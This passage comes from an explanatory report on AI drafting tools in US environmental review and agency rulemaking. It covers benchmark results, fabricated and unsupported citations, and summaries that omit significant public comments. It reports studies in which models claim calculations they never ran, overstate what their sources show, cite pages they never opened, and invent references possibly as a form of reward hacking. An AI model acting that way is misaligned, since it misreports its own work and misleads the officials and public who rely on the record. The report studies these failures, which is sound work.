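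If a saving of 1 to 5 hours is 15% of the work, a subsection takes about 7 to 33 hours to write by hand, which is reasonable for a technical section with half a dozen long references. An agent can produce a full draft in minutes, so if it saves at most 15% of the time, the experts must have expected most of the work to remain. Someone still has to read the sources, check the facts and correct the draft.

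The average time saved could also be far below the upper limit. Some of the Codex CLI drafts would have slowed the experts down, and a few of those could cancel out the time saved by several good ones. To measure the effect, researchers would have to time how long experts take to get comparable sections ready to sign, with and without an agent's draft.

OpenAI also expects average approval times for infrastructure to fall "from months to weeks" over time. This test does not support a change of that size, because it covered only the drafting of individual sections.

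### What the agents did not have to do

The experts gave the agents the reference documents used for the published section. In a real review, deciding which documents to use is a large part of the work. Someone has to discover, for example, that a state agency surveyed the same river last year, or that a 2012 study has a correction. An agent could therefore score a 5 on this test without showing that it would notice a missing survey.

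The instructions also settled most questions about what was important. In *State Farm*, the traffic safety agency lost because it never discussed airbags. If an expert had written instructions for that rule from the agency's published statement, neither the instructions nor the rubric would have mentioned airbags, and a draft that omitted them could have earned full marks. Using the published document as the answer key rewards a draft for covering what the agency covered, even when the agency overlooked something.

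The choice of sections also limits the results. Most of the 102 tasks involve describing a resource, such as water, wildlife or noise, or a project's effects on it. Only one involves writing a section on alternatives, and only three involve writing a statement of purpose and need. The researchers included few of these because they depend heavily on what the agency and the applicant want. But an agency uses these sections to explain which options it considered and why it rejected some of them, so the test provides almost no evidence on how well AI agents write the parts closest to the decision.

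Some features of the test may have made the agents look better than they were. The published statements are public, so a model may have seen some of them during training, and an agent with web access could have found the section it was supposed to write. OpenAI also reports that when the team reviewed failures, it found that some of the "errors" came from outdated references or weak grading criteria, and it changed the rubrics. If the team looked for bad rubrics only among the failures, these changes would tend to raise scores, because the team would miss rubrics that were too lenient.

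In other respects, the test was harder for the agents than real use would be. Nobody answered their questions or asked for a second version, and OpenAI expects expert feedback to improve the results.

OpenAI's most important caveat is that models may not flag incomplete, inconsistent or outdated sources unless someone explicitly tells them to. Suppose a folder contains a 2009 wetland map and a 2023 survey that shows a larger wetland. A model might take the acreage from the map, cite the map correctly and never mention the survey. The sentence would have record fidelity, but the draft would treat contrary evidence unfairly.

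Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria do not fully reflect "legal defensibility or project-specific nuance". A high score is good evidence that an agent can write a useful draft when given the right documents and a detailed outline, but much weaker evidence that the draft would survive a lawsuit.

### Finding the right passage

NEPAQuAD, an older test from the same laboratory, shows how much a model's answers depend on giving it the right text. Meyur, Phan and colleagues (2025) describe the test, a set of questions about impact statements, in *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting*.

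Experts chose nine impact statements, the longest nearly 900 pages, and picked ten important passages from each. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, wrote questions about each passage, along with answers and the text that supported them. After removing badly formatted and low-quality items, the researchers had 1,590 questions. About half were yes-or-no questions. The rest ranged from recalling a fact to comparing two things or solving a problem.

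The researchers also built a test pipeline called MAPLE and used it to test five models on the questions under four conditions. A model received no document, the whole impact statement, three passages retrieved by a search, or the exact passage the question was based on. MAPLE marked answers to closed questions as right or wrong. For open questions, 75% of the score came from GPT-4's comparison of the facts in the model's answer with those in the answer key, and 25% came from a mathematical measure of how similar the two texts were in meaning.

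| Model | No document | Whole document | Retrieved passages | Exact passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 67.0% | 63.7% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 66.5% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.8% | 65.9% | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.0% | 61.8% | 72.9% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.4% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 72.7% |

GPT-4, Mistral and Llama answered questions less well when given the whole document than when given no document. Giving the models three retrieved passages helped all of them. One reason the whole document did not help these three may be that they lost track of the relevant page among hundreds of others. But GPT-4 and Claude could take in only 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while the longest statement had more than 600,000. The researchers had to cut the text, so these two models may never have received the relevant page for some questions.

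A model that guesses will get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so scores of about 65% without any document are less impressive than they look. Closed questions were the easiest for every model. The hardest were problem-solving questions and "divergent" questions, which ask about possible consequences that the text does not state. These two types are also the closest to what an environmental review has to do, but there were only 11 problem-solving questions, so the scores for that type are not very reliable.

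The answer key was not fully reliable either. When experts checked a sample of 100 questions, they found 93% of GPT-4's answers correct. Phan, Acharya and colleagues report in *RAG vs. Long Context*, the first version of the study, that an earlier check found only 77% correct. They also found that models usually did better on questions about the early part of a document than about later parts. If the same were true of a drafting tool, it would be especially likely to miss a contrary finding on page 700 of an appendix.

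### Newer models

The models in the NEPAQuAD study are now very old, and those in the drafting test are more than a year old. The laboratory has since added NEPAQuAD to a larger collection of tests, *NEPABench* (Acharya, Meyur and colleagues, 2026). Its public description lists the tasks and the number of questions but gives no scores for newer models. Current agents would probably do better on the drafting tasks, but it is not known how much better, or whether they would make fewer of the errors that matter in court.

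Research in neighbouring fields gives some idea of what has improved. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems, on subjects such as air quality and cloud physics, that they had to solve by writing and running code. GPT-5.5, which is newer than the model in the drafting test, solved 97.6%. Arithmetic is therefore unlikely to be the main weakness of an agent that can run code.

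Even the best models tended to use the usual method when the conditions of a problem ruled it out, sometimes despite explicit instructions in the problem not to use it. An environmental review depends on such conditions. For example, a standard formula for how smoke spreads over flat ground may give the wrong answer for a power plant in a narrow valley, and the wrong calculation will look as professional as a correct one.

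Ran and colleagues also found rare cases, all in smaller models, in which the output reported a calculation that the model had not done. These cases matter here because PNNL, the laboratory that builds PermitAI, says it prefers small models for its own custom development to keep costs and energy use low. Drafting is among the tasks it has in mind for them.

*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,521 items based on real environmental enforcement cases in China. Medium-sized models came close to the leading ones on structured tasks, and using a larger model did not reliably fix problems with reasoning from evidence. Enforcement differs from environmental review, but both require an official to connect particular facts to a legal conclusion.

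## Why do models cite sources that do not exist or do not support the claim?

In the drafting test, letting a model work in steps improved its citations much less than its structure. Poor citations are a serious weakness in an agency's document, because citations connect its statements to the administrative record. A model writes references the way it writes everything else, by producing a plausible continuation of the text, and its training often rewards a guess over "I don't know". Giving the model real documents prevents most invented sources, but the model still often cites a real source for something the source does not say.

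### Four kinds of faulty citation

In May 2025, a commission under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report, which contains three kinds of faulty citation. The news outlet NOTUS checked the report's more than 500 sources, and Undark republished its findings in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025).

A fabricated citation refers to a source that does not exist. The MAHA report cited a JAMA Pediatrics study of adolescent anxiety and listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as its first author. Keyes said she had not written it, and the journal issue contains no study with that title. An agency cannot have considered a study that does not exist, so a fabricated citation violates record fidelity. It also gives a false account of the steps taken, because it implies that someone consulted the study.

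A citation can also refer to a real source but get the title, journal or authors wrong. The MAHA report said that a study by Mariana Figueiro had appeared in the journal Pediatrics, which never published it. Such an error makes the claim harder to trace to the record, but a court would probably treat it as harmless if readers can still find the study and it supports the claim. A citation that attaches a real author's name to a paper that does not exist is fabricated. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by whether the incorrect details still point to the same work.

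An unsupporting citation refers to a real source that does not say what the draft claims. The MAHA report cited a review as showing that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's statisticians, said that it did not cover therapy and compared antidepressants only with each other and with placebo. Such a citation does not provide the rational connection between evidence and conclusion that *State Farm* requires. The error is also easy to miss, because a checker may confirm that the source exists without reading it.

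A superseded source exists and says what the draft claims, but a newer source has replaced it. For example, a draft that cites a 2009 wetland map and ignores a 2023 survey treats contrary evidence unfairly. If the newer source is the agency's own finding, the draft may also lack the explanation that *Fox* requires. Legal sources can go out of date too. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real authority supports a legal claim only if its date, jurisdiction and status also fit.

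### How a model invents a reference

Models are trained on a very large number of references, which follow a strict format. If a draft needs a source on adolescent anxiety, a likely continuation is the surname of a researcher in that field, followed by a title on the subject, a suitable journal and a recent year. Each part fits the parts before it, but the cited work may not exist.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why training on more text does not simply remove such errors. In the first stage of training, a model learns what text is likely to look like. It can work out cases it has not seen when the facts follow a pattern, but some facts are arbitrary. For example, a model cannot work out a person's birthday from their name, so it must either have learned the date or guess.

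The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how often the model will have to guess. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in that text are about people whose birthday it gives exactly once. By a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of future questions of the same kind will be about people whose birthday the text never gave. There are 364 wrong dates for each of them, so a guess will almost always be wrong. In simplified form, Kalai and colleagues prove that:

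error rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − calibration gap − small corrections

The calibration gap measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. The first stage of training normally keeps this gap small, so the model in the example should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

This result does not mean that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered only from a fixed database, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never invent anything. The bound allows this because such a program has a large calibration gap.

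Much of a reference is arbitrary. A model may be able to infer the journal from a paper's subject, but not the page numbers or the fourth author. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three different titles and three different years, all wrong.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* that when models identified a real paper, they got the journal right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and invented the others. One likely reason is that writers often shorten a list of authors to the first author and "et al.", so that name appears more often than the rest in training data.

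Environmental reviews rely on many obscure sources, such as a county's survey of its culverts, which may appear in a single appendix. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more likely to admit ignorance about invented papers and artworks than about real but little-known ones. The paper suggests that models are more likely to guess about the real items because they have seen some trace of them.

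### Why models guess

Later stages of training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the tests that developers use often reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under that scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average −0.8 points, and the model would score higher by saying "I don't know".

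Training may also reward citations directly. If graders prefer a paragraph with five citations to one with two and don't look them up, invented citations score as well as real ones. Naboulsi tested this explanation on 900 questions about law, science and medicine, comparing the same models before and after the later stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% after those stages. Asking for citations also sharply increased fabrication in the later versions, while three of the four early versions fabricated less when asked.

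Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause, because the later versions may just be better at following an instruction to cite. Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions that most encouraged it, but this did not happen. Whatever the cause, an agency that tells a model to cite a source for every sentence may get more invented sources, particularly if it does not supply real ones.

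Training a model to search can have a similar side effect. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that newer DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models cited far more sources than older ones when they had no internet access, so their answers contained more fake references. The paper suggests that the models learned to cite while they had search tools and kept citing without them.

### The citation support rate

The citation support rate is the number of citations that support their claims, divided by the total number of citations. Suppose a draft section on wetlands makes ten claims with one citation each:

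- Seven citations are accurate and support their claims, though one of them is to a 2009 map that a newer survey has replaced.
- One gives the wrong journal for a study that does support the claim.
- One refers to a real report that does not contain the acreage in the draft.
- One refers to a study that does not exist.

The citation support rate is 8/10, or 80%. The outdated map counts as support, so a draft can score 100% and still rely on superseded evidence.

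The support rate also excludes claims without citations, so researchers often use citation recall. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the share of claims that their cited sources support. If the wetlands section contained five more uncited factual claims, its recall would be 8/15, or 53%, but its support rate would still be 80%.

### Error rates without search

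Early studies found very high rates of fabrication. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites older work on legal research in which general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of queries, and commercial tools with retrieval did so on 17–33%. These figures are now mostly of historical interest, but progress since then has been uneven. In a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models, also cited in *Commit or Abstain?*, GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

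The best recent figures for models without search come from Topaz and colleagues, who took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references and got every detail right in 31.8% of responses. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 54.6%.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, mainly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it answered, it fabricated 21.3% of references. For an agency, a refusal is much better than an invented source, because staff can see that something is missing.

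The test may have been harder than ordinary drafting because 50 of the 69 passages had originally contained a fabricated reference, and some of those may have had no obvious real paper to cite. The smallest model from each developer produced the fewest verifiable references. An agency that chooses a small model to save money therefore has more reason to supply the sources itself.

### Why real documents do not solve the problem

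RAG and web search give the model real titles and passages, so it can copy a reference instead of recalling one. But it still writes the claim by producing a plausible continuation, and nothing in that process forces the claim to match the source. If a passage is about the right wetland but does not give its size, the model may supply a number from elsewhere and cite the passage anyway.

Fan and colleagues measured this by running the same models with and without web search. The models had to answer research questions, half of them based on little-known papers, and cite sources. An AI model then looked up the sources and checked whether each reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim.

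| Model | Wrong references, no search | Wrong references, with search | Unsupported content, no search | Unsupported content, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search removed more than three-quarters of the wrong references, but over half of GPT-5.2's claims still lacked support. One reason is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly in that format. An agency can avoid that problem by converting its files to text first. Search did not help GPT-5.2 on legal questions, where its overall hallucination rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

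*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models that wrote research reports with web search. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

These figures approximate a citation support rate but may be somewhat too low. The test applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which it may not have been meant to cover. A model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as unsupported.

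A model's citations can become less reliable when it searches more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The team suggests that the models had too much material to combine. Agencies could face the same problem, since the record for a large project can contain thousands of documents.

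Hirsch and colleagues studied where such errors arise in three research systems that use several agents to search, take notes and write a report. Agents that handled one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the extracts from single documents had errors, compared with 62.0% of the summaries that combined several search results. The agent that assembled the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors in it. Most of these were missing or incomplete citations, and about 31% were hallucinations.

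Newer models also overstate what their sources show. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of AI-written reports with all the documents each report cited. In one example, a report favoured one method of generating images over another. A paper it cited found that the favoured method won in human ratings but lost on another test.

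The two GPT-5.6 models tested materially overstated about 23–32% of their conclusions, depending on the set of questions. The figure was 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. These percentages are not directly comparable with support rates, because they cover only broad conclusions, which are harder to get right than single facts. But an agency's explanation of its decision consists largely of such conclusions.

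Luna, a GPT-5.6 model, opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading full documents can reduce overstatement. But Luna overstated fewer conclusions than most of the other systems, so not opening sources explains only part of the problem.

Web search does not completely stop models from inventing sources either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by ten systems, mostly from 2025 or earlier, had probably never existed. The paper distinguished these from ordinary dead links by checking for old copies in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. For four OpenAI models, every broken link appeared to be invented.

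### Invented sources in government reports

Three government reports published in 2025 cited sources that did not exist. They show how such citations get through official review and how governments respond, though none was a federal rule or an environmental review.

NOTUS found that seven of the MAHA report's sources did not exist. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the problems "formatting issues" and said the report would be updated, according to Michigan Public's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025). She declined to say whether anyone had used AI. eWeek's *Alleged AI Controversy* reports that the Washington Post found "oaicite", a citation marker from OpenAI's models, in some of the report's web addresses. This strongly suggests that someone used an OpenAI model to find or format sources, but it does not show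 who or what wrote the text.

The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a 237-page report on welfare compliance for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes how Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a law professor there with a book outside her field that he had never heard of. The book did not exist. The report also cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, and the revised report disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, but not which errors the model caused.

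The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a ten-year education plan that cited about 450 sources, at least 15 of which did not exist. One was a 2008 film called Schoolyard Games. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) traced it to a University of Victoria style guide, where it was a made-up example of how to format a citation. A model could have learned the reference from that guide, but a careless person could also have copied it.

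The use of AI in the Newfoundland plan is therefore an inference. The education minister, Bernard Davis, insisted that nobody had used AI to create the report, according to the local broadcaster VOCM. The Independent reported in *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* that the two professors who led the work said they could "only assume" the errors arose within government. CTV News later reported false citations in a second provincial report, a health staffing plan by Deloitte.

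Deloitte and the Newfoundland minister said the errors did not affect their reports' recommendations, which may be true, especially since only about 3% of the sources in the Newfoundland plan were false. But if a recommendation stays the same when its source is removed, the source may never have been a reason for it. In the MAHA report, officials replaced five of the seven fabricated citations with completely different references. A federal agency that did this after issuing a rule would be offering new evidence for a conclusion it had already reached, which is close to a post hoc rationalisation.

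Schramm (2026) warned environmental professionals in a presentation, *Beyond the hype*, that agencies were already receiving AI-generated documents with fabricated citations and incorrect references to regulations. She did not say how many.

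## Can a model summarise comments and evidence without leaving out what matters?

When an agency uses a language model to condense thousands of public comments, there is a serious risk that the summary will omit a point that matters to the decision, even if every sentence in it is accurate. Staff will not find the omission by checking the summary's citations. If the missing point came from a significant comment, the agency may fail to answer it and lose in court. Models reliably classify whether a comment supports a proposal, but they are much less reliable at identifying its argument. There is little direct evidence on how often models miss an objection that the agency has to answer.

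### The duty to answer significant comments

The APA requires an agency to consider the comments it receives, but courts added the duty to answer them, which the text does not mention. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, explains that for decades courts treated this duty as part of arbitrary-and-capricious review. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described it as a procedural requirement of the APA itself, writing that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments".

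The Court made that statement in passing. According to SCOTUSblog's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, the justices were deciding whether an agency must use notice and comment before significantly revising an interpretive rule, and they unanimously held that it need not. Lower courts have still relied on the statement without hesitation, as Levin notes, and most administrative lawyers accept the duty.

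Under a common test, a comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require changing the rule. An agency does not have to answer comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. But it cannot satisfy the duty just by stating that it considered everything.

This test depends on how important a point is, not how many people made it. A single letter that identifies a serious error gives the agency an argument to answer, while fifty thousand postcards that say only "I oppose this rule" do not, though they may matter politically.

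In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to put a federal plan on hold because the EPA had not given a reasoned response to one objection, so the challengers were likely to win. The EPA had written the plan to reduce pollution that drifts from some states into others. Because of legal disputes, the plan would have applied to fewer states than the EPA had proposed, and industry commenters had objected that with reduced coverage it would no longer be cost-effective.

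Justice Barrett, dissenting, argued that only one comment in a large file had raised the objection, and that this comment was ambiguous at best. She also thought the error had probably not affected the EPA's decision. Her dissent is a good argument for more lenient review, but an agency cannot count on courts to adopt her view. If she was right about the comments, the EPA could have lost its plan because a summary left out one unclear passage.

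Even judges disagree about which comments are significant. Levin describes two appeals over a Treasury regulation on tax deductions for landowners who donate conservation rights over their land to a charity. The New York Land Conservancy had warned that one provision might discourage such gifts. One appeals court held that the Treasury's answer to this warning was too brief, while another held that the comment was too general to need one. The same uncertainty will arise when a model sorts comments, so the model should pass borderline cases to a person instead of discarding them.

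### One objection among 10,000 comments

Suppose an agency proposes to lower the height at which new bridges must stand above a river. It receives 10,000 comments:

- 9,940 are copies of a form letter that supports the change because it would save small towns money.
- 59 are individual letters that raise three other points. Construction would close roads, historic bridges need an exemption, and the rule conflicts with a state standard.
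- One is from an engineer, who points out that the agency's flood model uses rainfall records that end in 1995 and therefore underestimates recent floods.

A model might summarise the comments like this: "Nearly all commenters supported the proposal, mainly because it would reduce costs. Others raised road closures, historic bridges and consistency with state standards." Both sentences are accurate, but they leave out the rainfall records, so an official who reads only this summary will probably sign a final rule that does not mention them.

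The engineer's comment is significant because, if it is right, the agency has to change the flood model or explain why it is still adequate. If the agency doesn't address the comment, a court could find that it overlooked an important aspect of the problem, as in *State Farm*. Under *Chenery*, the agency's lawyers could not repair the omission by defending the model in court.

The summary could also accurately add that "one commenter raised technical concerns about flooding", but this would not help much because the official still would not know what to answer.

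Agencies can measure such omissions with a simple ratio called coverage:

coverage = material points addressed ÷ material points raised

A material point is one that would make a comment significant. A summary addresses a material point if a reader could tell from the summary what the agency has to answer. The bridge comments raise five material points (costs, closures, historic bridges, the state standard and the flood model) and the summary addresses four, so its coverage is 80%. If the agency counted comments instead of points, coverage would be 99.99%, because the summary represents 9,999 of the 10,000 comments.

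High coverage may still not be enough. Suppose a tool has a 98% chance of catching each material point, and a docket (the file of documents and comments for one rule) contains 40 of them. If the errors are independent, the tool has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) of missing at least one.

A coverage score counts every point equally, although the flood model matters far more than a few road closures, so the score should come with a list of the missing points. The number of material points also depends on judgement, as the two tax cases show. And someone has to read the comments to find out what the tool missed, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Measuring coverage is therefore most practical on a sample of comments or on an old docket.

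The example is only slightly exaggerated. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) retrieved 9,438 comments from two federal dockets and discarded 6,923 of them as near-duplicates. Technical comments from the public are not rare either. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies over ten years and used models to label them. The models labelled nearly one in ten comments from individuals as technical.

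### Right position, wrong argument

Some agency tools mainly record which side a commenter is on. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses one that classifies each comment as supporting a proposed rule, opposing it or neutral, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Such a tool could correctly classify the engineer as an opponent but leave out the engineer's reason for opposing the rule.

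Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, tested how well models identify positions and arguments. They gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about which foods stores must stock to accept federal food benefits. In one test, the models described each comment's main argument in their own words. In another, they chose from 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed for the same comments. The team checked the answers against 150 comments that people had labelled.

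| Model | Themes it came up with on its own | Correct position (with categories) | Correct theme (with categories) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 232 | 93% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 237 | 93% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 162 | 91% | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 137 | 92% | 41% |

The best of the four models chose the right theme much more often than the worst, but it was still wrong about 30% of the time. An agency that tested only for position would conclude that all four were equally good.

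When the four models labelled each comment's theme in their own words, they all agreed on only 1.4% of comments. This understates their consistency, because labels such as "healthy food access" and "nutrition access" counted as different despite meaning nearly the same thing. When the models used the researchers' categories, they all agreed on 29.9%. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from comments that make several points, and Najera and colleagues argue that more than one label is often reasonable. The human labels also represent only one reading of the comments.

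If several labels for a comment are reasonable, an agency should not rely on any one of them. One convenience-store worker wrote that requiring a fixed number of items on display would make perishable food spoil. Gemini labelled this "inventory waste", while Llama and Mistral labelled it "small business impact". The second label is accurate, but an official who read only that label would not learn about the spoiled food, which is the concern that needs an answer.

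Najera and colleagues recommend running several models and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. This is a sensible way to allocate staff time, but it will not catch an argument that every model overlooks.

### Comments that the model never reads

A comment can also be lost before it reaches the model. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, collected 786,197 comments sent to the EPA between 2010 and 2022, and 56.8% of them consisted only of an attachment. Organisations often submit comments as PDFs. A tool that reads only the text box on the comment website will miss attachment-only comments, however good the model is.

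Extracting text from attachments is a solvable problem. Fan and Yao recovered the text of 92.4% of a sample of attachments, using character recognition for scanned pages. But extraction can fail in many ways across a large collection. Spangher and colleagues could extract usable text from only about 71% of their comments, partly because some files were unreachable or unreadable.

Software may also cut long comments short. Fan and Yao initially gave their model only the first 1,400 characters of each comment, roughly a long paragraph, which cut off text in 18.77% of the cases it judged. Raising the limit to 5,000 characters reduced the share to 1% and did not change their main conclusions. An agency can tolerate fewer omissions than a statistical study can, because the important objection may be on page 12 of one letter.

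### What Canada's official summaries left out

Canada's government used language models, with human review at several stages, to process more than 64,600 responses to a consultation on its AI strategy. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared the official summaries of two topics with what people had written. Each summary was six sentences long. The one on education covered about 2,500 usable responses, and the one on safety and trust covered about 2,750.

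Mahajan used software that converts text into numbers so that passages with similar content get similar numbers. Each participant's score measured how similar their response was to the closest sentence in the summary. On average, these scores were 9.1% lower for education and 8.0% lower for trust than if the summary had consisted of six randomly chosen responses. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the government, since members of the public probably write more like each other than like officials.

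Mahajan counted participants as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure, 16.9% were excluded on education and 15.3% on trust. These totals are less informative than the breakdown by group, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that line. On trust, 88.1% of the group that distrusted technology and its oversight were excluded, compared with none of the group that discussed how to build public trust. On education, 78.6% of those who criticised how schools adopt technology were excluded, compared with none of those who wrote about workforce skills.

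Dissent does not fully explain who was excluded. Only 0.7% of a group sceptical of AI in education were excluded, compared with 50.2% of a group that wanted transparency and regulation. The summary on trust also mentioned strong scepticism.

Mahajan also compared key phrases. About 77% of the phrases in the education summary and 83% of those in the trust summary came from participants, but only 13% and 18% of the participants' phrases appeared in the summaries. Mahajan overstates the problem in calling this gap inconsistent with good-faith compression, because six sentences cannot contain most of the phrases in thousands of responses, however fairly someone chooses them. A low percentage would also be acceptable under American law if the missing phrases were repetitive or immaterial.

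The study still shows how a summary can pass an accuracy check while almost entirely leaving out whole groups of critics, though it does not establish whether the models or the human reviewers caused the omission.

### Does it matter who wrote the comment?

An agency should give the same argument the same attention whoever makes it. Kim and colleagues tested whether models do this. They removed signs of the writer's identity from 182 real comments, then had eight models summarise each comment under 32 invented identities. Each identity had a name and an occupation, and the identities differed in race, gender and whether the writer was a financial analyst or a street vendor.

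Gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent. Occupation had a consistent but small effect. When the writer was a street vendor, the summary was about 1% less similar to the original comment and its language was 0.7 school grades simpler. Adding spelling and grammar mistakes made almost no difference, which is good news for people who write in a second language. The gap between occupations seemed larger for weaker comments, but this finding was exploratory.

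A 1% average difference could come from minor wording differences in every summary, or from the more serious problem of a few summaries dropping an argument completely. The similarity measure cannot distinguish these cases, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it reflects shared topics more than faithful reasoning.

An audit by Fan and Yao gives another reason for caution about such measures, which Mahajan's results also depend on. They used text similarity to judge whether the EPA had changed a requirement's substance or only its wording, then judged the same cases themselves without seeing the software's answers. The software's agreement with them was only 0.137, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Text similarity can miss a change from "must" to "may", which turns a duty into a choice but barely alters the sentence's wording.

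Spangher and colleagues found much larger differences when they asked models to write comments themselves. Across 558 dockets, only 18–30% of the points models made without special help matched a point made by a real commenter. GPT-5 mini made procedural points more often than people did (60.3% of its points, compared with 15.7% of theirs) and drew on experience less often (0.8%, compared with 5.8%). Most of the models agreed least with labour unions. Telling a model to write as a union member changed its position more than its arguments.

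Spangher and colleagues worry that a summarising tool with the same tendencies would give an agency "what the median lawyer would have said". That is possible, but they did not test summaries. A model summarising a union's letter does not have to predict the union's concerns, because they are in the letter. The study's results are much stronger evidence against using simulated comments in place of real ones.

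### How models could help agencies answer more comments

Models also have advantages. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group comments by the issues they raise and to document how the agency addressed each objection. The agency could count form letters as a sign of public concern without treating each copy as separate technical evidence. In the bridge example, this would reduce 9,940 letters to one entry and leave staff with 60 others. Staff can easily read 60 letters in full, so the model would be best used to remove duplicates rather than to summarise.

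Software can also look for comments that the agency has not answered. Spangher and colleagues built a system that links comments to the agency's responses. In a test on the FCC's 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, where the agency had cited some comments by number, the system found 88% of about 1,200 known links. Fan and Yao built a system that matches comments to individual requirements in a rule. Its agreement with human readers on whether a comment addressed a requirement was 0.82, on the same scale as before.

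These results are promising, but both systems begin with a filter that discards unlikely matches. Fan and Yao did not measure how many real matches theirs discarded. In the other system, an intermediate filter did very poorly in tests for six agencies, including the Energy Department and the Food and Drug Administration, though the tests used few examples. An agency that wants to avoid omissions needs to know what such filters discard.

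Across all agencies, Spangher and colleagues linked about 18% of comments to a response. After they grouped near-identical comments, the share ranged from 27% to 87%, depending on the agency. Staff can check the unlinked comments before they sign a rule. An unlinked comment does not prove that the agency broke the law, because the comment may not have been significant or the software may have missed the response.

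The EPA's behaviour is consistent with the principle that agencies should not decide by counting comments. Fan and Yao studied 12,243 proposed requirements in EPA rules and found that the agency revised 69.0% of those that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. But among requirements in the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Requirements with at least one opponent were no more likely to change than those with at least one supporter. The study cannot show whether the EPA followed the best arguments, because it did not measure their quality.

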